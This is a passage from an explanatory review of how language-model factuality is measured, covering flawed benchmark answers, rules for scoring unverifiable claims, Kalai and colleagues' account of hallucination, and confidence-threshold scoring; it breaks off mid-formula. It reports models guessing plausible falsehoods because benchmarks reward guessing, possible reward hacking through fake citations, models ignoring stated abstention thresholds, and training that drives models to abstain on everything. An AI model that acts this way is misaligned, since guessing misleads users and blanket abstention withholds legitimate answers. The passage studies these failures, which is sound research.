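Rules that make questions easy to grade also restrict what the tests cover. Wei and colleagues excluded questions whose answers could change, and Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources could not be reconciled. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar test limited to facts that Wikipedia supports and that are stable or tied to a date. Haas and colleagues also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict AI developers' use of their pages. They note that some of SimpleQA's facts may appear on very few sites.

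These benchmarks therefore leave out the claims that are hardest to observe. None could include a question about when the goods train passed the closed station in 1931, or whether a passenger had a headache and told nobody. The questions can still be very difficult, but the difficulty is in remembering an obscure published fact. A model could score highly and still mishandle a claim that no source covers.

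### Outdated reference answers

The 2023 SelfAware benchmark gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common outdated reference answers are in five well-known benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change over time. Then, in July 2025, they searched the web for current answers and compared them with the reference answers and the answers of eight models.

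Their drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose reference answer no longer matches the current one. Their misleading rate is the share of those questions on which a model gave the current answer but would be scored wrong against the benchmark's reference answer. Both measures leave out questions whose answers cannot change, so the fourth column below multiplies the second column by the third to estimate how much of the whole benchmark is outdated.

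| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Outdated share of all questions | Highest misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** (2017) | 2% | 37% | 1% | 20% |
| **BoolQ** (2019) | 14% | 64% | 9% | 17% |
| **Natural Questions** (2019) | 10% | 24% | 2% | 24% |
| **TruthfulQA** | 20% | 37% | 7% | 23% |
| **SelfAware** (2023) | 11% | 28% | 3% | 22% |

Outdated reference answers are a serious problem for questions about current affairs, but they have a modest effect on a benchmark as a whole. Even on TruthfulQA, where the effect was largest, they would have lowered a model's total score by at most about 5%. They harm well-informed models most. GPT-4o-mini, which gave the current answer most often, had among the highest misleading rates on all five benchmarks.

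Jiang and colleagues' current answers are also records, which a language model extracted from search results. Reviewers found about 90% of the answers in a sample accurate. At worst, failed searches would account for about ten percentage points of each drift score.

### Mistaken answers in an expert-level benchmark

Reference answers can also be wrong from the start, especially when few people can check them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led the creation of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present as a test of expert knowledge. The research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 of the chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official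 answers to these questions and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

Ríos suggests that many of the errors came from how the makers selected questions. They wanted questions that leading models failed, and a model fails a question whenever its answer differs from the reference answer, even if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. Discarding the questions that models pass leaves 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 flawed ones. About a third of the remaining reference answers would then be wrong, up from 5% of the original set.

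The makers had already made corrections before Ríos reported the audit in July 2025. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, in April they removed all the errors that members of the public had correctly flagged in a bug bounty programme, along with questions that were easy to answer with a web search. Scale Labs adds that they replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. Removing searchable questions makes the test harder, but it also removes answers that an outsider could easily have checked. SimpleQA's makers, by contrast, required published sources for every answer.

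A later project, *HLE-Verified*, revised the exam and tested seven leading models on both versions. Their accuracy was 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original wording or reference answer was wrong. At least some of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore due to errors in the benchmark.

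## How is a claim scored when the sources neither support nor contradict it?

A long answer usually contains some claims that a checker cannot find in any source. Suppose a model writes a biography of a railway engineer that says he kept bees, and the encyclopedia article about him does not mention bees. He may have kept them anyway, so the claim is unverifiable from the article, but anyone scoring the biography has to decide how to count it.

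A scorer can count a claim that is missing from the source as false, which database researchers call the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which they call the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption suits a complete record such as a timetable, because if it lists no train at 3 a.m., no train is due then. An encyclopedia leaves out most of what happened to the people in it, so the open-world assumption suits it better. A scorer who uses that assumption must still decide whether to drop unknown claims, give them credit or report them separately.

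### A ten-claim biography

Suppose the biography makes ten claims, and the article supports six of them. The seventh is that the engineer finished a viaduct in 1904, but the article gives 1902. The article doesn't mention the other three: that he kept bees, that his colleagues respected him, and that he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A second system also writes a biography of him with ten claims, of which the article supports seven and contradicts three.

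| Rule for absent claims | First biography | Second biography | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Count them as false** | 6 of 10 = 60% | 7 of 10 = 70% | Second |
| **Exclude them** | 6 of 7 = 86% | 7 of 10 = 70% | First |
| **Accept them** | 9 of 10 = 90% | 7 of 10 = 70% | First |

The ranking of the two systems reverses when the rule changes. If the article is accurate on the seven claims it covers, between six and nine of the first biography's claims are true. The first rule therefore gives the lowest possible share of true claims, and the third gives the highest. Excluding absent claims gives the correct share only if absent claims are true as often as covered ones. That is doubtful, because absent claims often concern obscure details, which a model is more likely to get wrong.

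The rules also reward different ways of writing. If the first system adds that the engineer "loved the countryside", which the article doesn't mention either, its score falls to 55% under the first rule, stays at 86% under the second and rises to 91% under the third. Training a model to maximise the third score would encourage vague filler that sources are unlikely to contradict. Training it to maximise the first would discourage filler, but it would also discourage true claims about little-known facts.

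These rules all score the three absent claims the same way, although the article's omissions are much stronger evidence against one of them. Let *m* be the probability that the article would mention a claim if the claim were true, and assume that the article mentions no false claims. By Bayes' rule, a claim's absence multiplies the odds that it is true by 1 − *m*. An encyclopedia would almost certainly mention a Nobel Prize, so *m* might be 0.99, and the odds would fall to a hundredth of their previous value. For the claim about the bees, *m* might be 0.05, and the odds would fall by only 5%. Counting every absent claim as false amounts to setting *m* to 1 for all of them, and ignoring absence amounts to setting it to 0.

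### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced an influential way of scoring long answers one claim at a time. They tested it on biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages:

1. A model receives the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name.
2. Another model splits the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. A human annotator corrects the list.
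3. A second annotator labels each fact irrelevant, or checks it against English Wikipedia and labels it supported or not supported.
4. The number of supported facts, divided by the number of all facts, gives the score for that biography. The model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it agreed to write.

A fact that the source doesn't mention has no label of its own, so it counts as an error. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a chosen source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true. They also assume that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself.

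ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. To find out why PerplexityAI did not do better, Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported facts. Thirteen of them each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Finding another seven required reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the fact were true. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. This is good evidence that she wasn't in it, since such pages usually list casts and roles. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. His page did not mention any donations, but that is much weaker evidence that the claim is false, because many people's donations go unrecorded.

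Three of the 30 were annotators' mistakes, typically because a fact was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. One annotator rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page confirms. Even with a fixed source, whether a fact is judged absent depends on how much of the source someone reads.

Irrelevant facts lower the score too. Annotators labeled a fact irrelevant when they thought it should be removed without being checked, but the published percentages add up only if these facts stay in the total. Without them, ChatGPT would score about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%. However, some irrelevant facts depended on an earlier unsupported fact, so excluding them could hide errors.

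ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became more obscure. Models are less accurate about obscure people, but Wikipedia may also contain less information about them. If claims missing from Wikipedia are counted as errors, we can't tell from the score how much of the drop is due to each cause.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to label each fact true or false, again without a third option. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same formula and assumptions.

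### Searching more widely and dropping claims

Using a larger source can reduce the number of true claims missing from it. SAFE, a method from 2024, checks each claim with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It first removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, then labels the others supported or not supported. A true claim that the search doesn't confirm still counts against the answer, but this should happen less often than with Wikipedia alone.

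According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics argued that the relevance check removes many claims that could have been checked. These critics proposed VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. *Nomad* (2026) describes an exploratory research system that uses a similar filter. The system prompts a model to extract specific facts, such as dates and names, and to leave out opinions and general statements.

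Such a filter would probably remove the statement that the engineer's colleagues respected him and keep the claims about bees and the Nobel Prize. Filler then does not affect the score. But an answer with one correct date and two pages of generalities could score 100%, so a reader would also need to know how many claims the filter removed.

Researchers also use these labels to test other methods. In *TruthTorchLM*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) compare ways of predicting whether a model's statements are true. Claims from long answers usually have no reference answers, so the researchers treat SAFE's verdicts as the correct labels. If SAFE wrongly rejects a true but obscure claim, a method that accepts the claim scores lower.

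Some metrics compare an answer with a reference text instead of the web. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues test one from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents. The metric splits both texts into claims and measures how far they agree. The researchers changed names, dates and other details in correct answers, and the metric's scores followed the amount of damage better than those of models that graded the answers directly. But these changes mostly contradicted the reference, so the test provides little evidence of how the metric treats true claims that the reference leaves out.

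### "Not enough info"

A claim that the sources neither support nor contradict can be given a third label, so that it isn't forced into "supported" or "refuted". FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, made this approach familiar. Its annotators wrote claims, compared them with Wikipedia and labelled each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, use the same three labels for claims that language models make. They started with 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media and split the models' answers into 1,913 claims. For each claim, they searched the web and kept up to ten pages from approved sources, such as government sites and newspapers. Three annotators read the pages and judged whether the claim was true at a stated date.

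They found that 929 claims were supported, 250 were refuted and 559 did not have enough information. The other 175 were statements such as opinions, which cannot be true or false. If the 559 are counted as not supported, 53% of the 1,738 claims that could be true or false were supported. Excluding the 559 raises the figure to 79%, and counting them as supported raises it to 86%.

A third label such as "not enough info" can hide careless checking, because someone who gives up after a minute and someone who reads every page may both choose it. FEVER's scoring makes careless checking by automated systems easier to hide, because a system must cite the right evidence to get credit for "supported" or "refuted" but not for "not enough info".

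When one annotator found evidence and the other two did not, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict based on evidence. All but two claims had at least one page to read, so the label rarely meant that the search had found nothing. But they excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken annotators too much time, so a true claim recorded only in a PDF would receive the same label as an invented one.

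Finding evidence is also harder for some models than judging it. Niwa and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 when given the passage the annotators had relied on and 0.70 when it had to find the passage among several pages. The score of a small Japanese model, Llama-3.1-Swallow, fell from 0.69 to 0.46.

Researchers may also merge this label with contradiction when they calculate the final score. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has separate labels for contradicted claims and claims without enough information, but its metric flags an answer if it contains either. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) includes instructions that put both kinds in a single list of unsupported claims. Combining them may be reasonable for a system that should only repeat its documents, since an addition is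 a fault there even if it is true. But the resulting score measures faithfulness to the documents, so reporting it as the share of false claims would be misleading.

### Belnap's four values

Sources can also disagree. One newspaper might report that the engineer kept bees and another that he was allergic to them and never kept any. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses "not enough evidence" both for claims that the search results do not cover and for claims on which they conflict. But the checker should look further when evidence is missing, and ask which source is more reliable when sources conflict.

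In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed four values that keep these cases apart. They describe what information a computer has received about a claim:

| | No information against it | Information against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Information for it** | True | Both |
| **No information for it** | Neither | False |

*On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) explains that Belnap described the first and last of these as "told true" and "told false". A computer can be told that a false claim is true, so these values, unlike Łukasiewicz's third value, do not describe the facts.

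Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, applied the four values to graders. They asked a model separately whether it could verify each proposed answer and whether it could refute it. Two yeses gave "both", and two noes gave "neither". They tested six models on 400 answers based on SimpleQA and 400 based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Half the answers in each set were correct.

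The graders scored higher when they could abstain. On the SimpleQA answers, the three larger models had an average macro-F1 of 0.74 on the answers they labelled true or false, compared with 0.66 when they had to choose true or false for every answer. But they labelled only 58% of the answers true or false, and the method took about twice as much computing. The comparison also favours the four-valued method because its score leaves out the answers it abstained on, which may have been the hardest. A fairer test would let the ordinary grader skip the 42% of answers it is least certain about.

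The models also used the extra values very differently. On the SimpleQA answers, GPT models returned "both" 59% of the time and "neither" about 0.1% of the time, while Claude models returned "both" 20% of the time and "neither" 30%. The models had no documents, so "both" meant that a model had rated an answer as both verifiable and refutable, not that two sources disagreed. Since the models graded the same answers, the large differences must come from the models themselves.

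In a separate medical example, the grader returned "neither" for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. Allen and colleagues explain that low-dose aspirin protects some patients' hearts but carries a risk of bleeding for others. This is information for and against the claim, so "both" would arguably have been the better label.

### Accepting what is plausible

Some instructions let a grader accept a claim because it is plausible. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to answer as if they were writing on an earlier date. For example, a description of Twitter written as of 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk later bought it. To produce training material, they ask GPT-5.4 to criticise sets of claims written by other models, and to mark an answer right if all the claims respect the date and are "factually plausible under the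 cutoff". The cutoff is the date in the question, not GPT-5.4's training cutoff.

GPT-5.4 receives the topic, the date and the claims, but no source to check them against. It can still catch errors about well-known subjects. One answer placed the Olympic Village for the 2020 Tokyo Games in Musashino Forest Park. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the park was a sports venue and the village was in the Harumi district. A critic without that knowledge could easily have found the claim plausible.

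Ding and colleagues use a stricter standard when they test the trained models. A claim counts as accurate only if information from before the date supports it, so an absent claim counts as inaccurate. They also measure leakage, the share of claims that depend on later information. An absent claim does not count as leakage, so a model could reduce its leakage rate by inventing details, but this would lower its accuracy.

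The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rose from 61.7% to 66.2% after training on criticisms from GPT-5.4, which had been told to accept plausible claims and check dates. When GPT-5.4 was instead told to reject unsupported claims and was not asked to check dates, training on its criticisms left accuracy at 61.8%. This does not show that accepting plausible claims is the better policy, because the date checks could also explain the difference.

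A grader that applied the plausibility rule to the engineer's biography without the encyclopedia article would probably reject only the Nobel Prize. The score would be 90%, the same as if the grader had the article and accepted every absent claim. But it would accept the wrong date for the viaduct, because without the article 1904 is as plausible as 1902.

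## Why do language models give false answers that sound right?

A language model that doesn't know when the engineer finished his viaduct will usually write something like "1904", which looks just like a correct answer. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of his dissertation each gave a different wrong title, though all three titles would suit a computer scientist.

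Kalai and colleagues trace plausible but false answers to two stages of training. They prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict its training text, leads to errors even if every sentence in that text is true. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors survive this stage because the usual tests reward guessing. Georgia Tech's OMSCS programme, where one of the researchers teaches, has announced a later version of the paper for the journal *Nature*, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

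### From judging statements to generating them

The proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging them. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. A classifier then labels each statement in a mixture as valid or an error. Half of the mixture is valid statements, in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half is errors picked at random from E, all equally likely.

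Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The model's rate of generated errors then obeys

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
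- **err_iiv** is the share of the mixture that the classifier labels wrongly. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
- **|V| / |E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the 1/|E| threshold and how often the training text contains them.

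For a model that answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The classifier can accept errors or reject valid statements. If it accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier rejects valid statements, some share of the training text lies below the threshold, and about the same share of a calibrated model's output must too. The valid statements below the threshold are few and each has a very low probability, so most of that output must be errors.

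In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, says that "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He immediately adds an exception for a model that always says "I don't know", since it makes no errors. The term δ covers this case. If 90% of the responses in the training text are real answers and the other 10% are "I don't know", this model has a δ of 0.9, and the inequality no longer requires it to make any errors.

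Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model generated statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. Training that finds such improvements therefore removes the difference. Measurements of GPT-4 fit this explanation, since its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training.

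### A stranger's birthday

Many facts follow patterns that a model can learn. Someone who has read enough English can spell words correctly in new sentences. But a person who knows a million birthdays is no better at working out a stranger's, because birthdays don't depend on one another or on people's names.

The best that a model can do for a stranger is to give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. None of these exceeds 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one, and labels half of the mixture wrongly. If the training text always answers such questions with a date, then δ is zero and the inequality gives

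err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 = 363/364

This is about 99.7%, and a random guess is in fact wrong 364 times in 365.

To estimate how often a model will face such questions, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They build on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, and extend its result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the text. With a probability of at least 99%,

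err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Suppose the text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20% of these statements are about a person whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 0.2. The second term is about 0.005, and the third, which allows for chance in sampling, is about 0.015. Subtracting both from the singleton rate shows that a calibrated model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, if questions mention people as often as the text does. This minimum approaches 20% with more text, but would be about 8% with only a million statements. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method can keep errors close to the singleton rate, so the estimate is nearly exact in large samples.

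We can use the birthdays the model saw only once to estimate how many others it missed. Its errors need not be on the ones it saw once, since it can memorise those. If we remove one statement at random from the text, there is a 20% chance that the rest never mentions that person's birthday. A new question from the same source is in almost the same position, so about 20% of new questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used it to estimate the probability of events missing from a sample.

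The result assumes that correct answers are random and independent, which is nearly true of birthdays but less so of dissertation titles. It is also hard to test on real models because, as *Innovation* (2026) notes, researchers can estimate both the share of unseen facts and the miscalibration only indirectly. The paper looks for a weaker condition that implies hallucination and is easier to measure.

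### Errors that learning can fix

Some errors occur because a model is too weak for its task. For example, the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" need different pronouns before "mind", but the two words before the pronoun are "out of" in both. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two will therefore choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time. A model that can use the whole sentence avoids this error.

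DeepSeek-V3 made a similar mistake when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The question contained everything needed to answer it, as with the claim that a train which arrived before 8:14 also arrived before 8:20, so better use of prior knowledge was enough to get it right.

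For a stranger's birthday, by contrast, a better model will estimate that its guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but more reasoning won't improve those odds. It needs an observation, such as a birth certificate or a page that copies one. Later models trained on that page may recall the date as parametric knowledge, but somebody had to look it up first. The same is true of most dates, names and figures in a biography.

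Other errors fall between these cases. Training text contains myths, and a model that learns the text more accurately may repeat them more faithfully. Some answers follow from information the model already has but take too much computation to find, such as the contents of an encrypted message without the key. Search doesn't help with miscounted letters. It can supply missing facts, but when it fails to find them, the model still has to either guess or decline to answer.

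### The incentive to guess

A model could avoid hallucinations by admitting when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It also argues that making models more accurate will not end hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

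Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will therefore rank higher than one that knows the same facts but abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but it could still score an abstention below a useful answer that contained a hallucination.

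They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not be enough while developers compete mainly on other tests. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but they do not measure the effect of those incentives on any model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis does not separate errors caused by missing knowledge from those caused by rewarding guesses.

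### Confidence thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers, as the SimpleQA paper had suggested, and state the scoring rule in every question. Test designers would choose a threshold *t* and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would still earn 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

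To see why, let *x* be the penalty. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*x*. Answering and abstaining should be equally good when *p* = *t*, so

*t* − (1 − *t*)*x* = 0, and therefore *x* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A higher *p* makes the expected score positive and a lower one makes it negative. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score for answering is −0.6.

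| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **0.75** | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| **0.9** | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Other papers scale the same rule differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *t* points for a correct answer, subtracts *t* for a wrong one and gives zero for an abstention. At a threshold of *t* = 0.85, a correct answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

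Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks, including programming tests, to state the confidence threshold for answering. When the threshold is hidden, some penalties favour a model that answers often and others favour one that often abstains. A single model can do best at every threshold if it is told the threshold and adjusts when it answers, an ability they call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

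### Objections to the scoring

The scoring penalizes all wrong answers equally, so a date that is off by one day loses as many points as a dangerous medical error. A biography with one false claim counts as wrong even if the other 49 claims are true. Kalai and colleagues accept these limits but argue that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error causes, which varies with the user and the task, while a stated threshold is fair even if it is arbitrary.

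A more serious difficulty is that a model's confidence may not show which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores. Many wrong answers still have the same confidence as right ones. With the distributions used in the simulation, a confidence threshold strict enough to cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions would also remove about 54% of the correct answers. Calibration makes confidence accurate on average, but withholding low-confidence answers works well only if confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones.

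*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that limited memory can make it impossible to separate facts from falsehoods by confidence. In its mathematical model, the best way to store random facts in too little space gives the same high confidence to all of the facts and to some falsehoods. Any threshold that lets through a fact therefore lets through those falsehoods too. A penalty would not help with them, because the model is as confident in them as it is in the facts.

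Low thresholds also make little difference when there are only two possible answers, since one of them always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Jiang (2026) proves a related result in *Answer or Abstain* for models that learn to sort examples into two categories. In the worst case, being able to abstain doesn't help at thresholds up to 0.5. Above that, the benefit depends on what the model has to learn.

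Developers could also use the scoring to train models, but this can teach the models to abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) describes this problem in a common training method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, an abstention is reinforced in any group where all the other answers are wrong. Most groups are like this early in training, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and calls it a caveat to Kalai and Vempala's programme.

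### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Tests in 2026 found that stating a penalty often has little effect on when models answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were extreme. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports somewhat better results for the *Nature* version. Four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored worse than a model that always abstains.

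Moon examined 12 versions of small open models to find out what makes them abstain. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. When the instructions added that the reply must be either an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%, but with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording rather than the threshold, so a high abstention rate does not show that a model follows the threshold rule.

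These models also made little use of the threshold when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B used both its confidence and the threshold, but gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. Low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience show that some leading models now often decline obscure questions, but that benchmark does not vary the threshold.

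A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct and used questions with known answers to turn its reply into a probability. At a threshold of 0.5, the program let through answers to 46% of questions, 71% of them right. The models given the "I abstain" line answered 7%, with 82% right, and scored lower overall. But the probabilities must also be accurate for new questions. After calibration on TriviaQA, the program let through too many wrong answers on PopQA, another set of factual questions, and at a threshold of 0.75 it scored worse than always abstaining.

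Training has had mixed results. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models' errors on difficult mathematics problems fell quickly as the threshold rose. *CalibraRL* (2026) improved calibration on three sets of factual questions by adjusting the reward for abstaining. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a small model learned to abstain on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

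Moon trained another small model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds largely corrected this, and the model then answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But its caution depended on the wording of the question. When Moon asked it to reply in a few words, it went back to answering 93% of questions.

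## Do language models represent truth separately from plausibility?

To use a confidence threshold well, a model must internally distinguish claims it has good grounds for from claims that merely sound right. Some researchers argue that language models make no such distinction. Others have looked for it in the probabilities that models give to sentences and in the numbers that models compute while processing those sentences.

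### The epistemia argument

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk from one likely word to the next. Nothing in this procedure refers to the world, so true and false continuations differ only in how likely they are. On this account, hallucinations are a normal result of the procedure, and correct answers appear when likely text happens to match the facts.

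Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result epistemia, a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". One of them wrote in Scientific American that "where a human judges, a model correlates." Their thesis is partly about users. A search engine returns several documents and leaves the user to compare them, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer, so the user can skip the comparison. They consider this harmful even when the answer is right. They don't expect larger models to solve the problem, and they think letting models look things up makes answers more convincing without giving the models knowledge.

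The point about users could hold whatever happens inside a model, but the claim that models cannot tell true continuations from false ones depends on how models work. The argument for that claim has a gap, because the task of predicting text does not determine what a network learns in order to do it. Someone who had to guess the next line of a railway log would do better by working out where the trains were, and a network that predicts text might likewise learn to keep track of facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models cannot represent uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's well-calibrated probabilities after pretraining, or with the finding that Gemma 3 27B used its own confidence in deciding whether to answer.

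### Rating news outlets

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which uses the term epistemia, also reports an experiment. The researchers gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets' editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. The models recognised 85–97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, about a third of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with others.

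The researchers then removed the homepages and gave the models only the web addresses. On F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini got 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the page. The models could therefore achieve most of their success without reading anything the outlet had published.

This is good evidence that the models relied on prior knowledge, but prior knowledge is a reasonable basis for rating an outlet's reliability. Reliability is a general feature of an outlet, so an editor who knew the outlet could also rate it from its name. The experiment did not test whether models could judge whether individual news reports were true, so it can't show whether they distinguish a true report from a plausible one.

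The comparison with people also supports the thesis less than it may seem to. Fifty participants in Rome followed the same procedure as a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash: they ranked five of six criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both assessed, the system caught all the unreliable ones but rejected many reliable ones, while the participants' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both put factual accuracy first. After that, the system gave weight to whether an outlet disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the participants looked more at emotive language and writing style. If either relied on surface plausibility, the participants arguably did so more than the system.

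Loru and colleagues infer how the models work mainly from the keywords the models gave to explain their ratings, and they acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. A model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the rating.

### The probability of a sentence

The claim that models distinguish only likely from unlikely text is easier to test directly, because researchers can read a model's probabilities. For a sentence of *n* words,

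P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 given word 1) × … × P(word *n* given all the earlier words)

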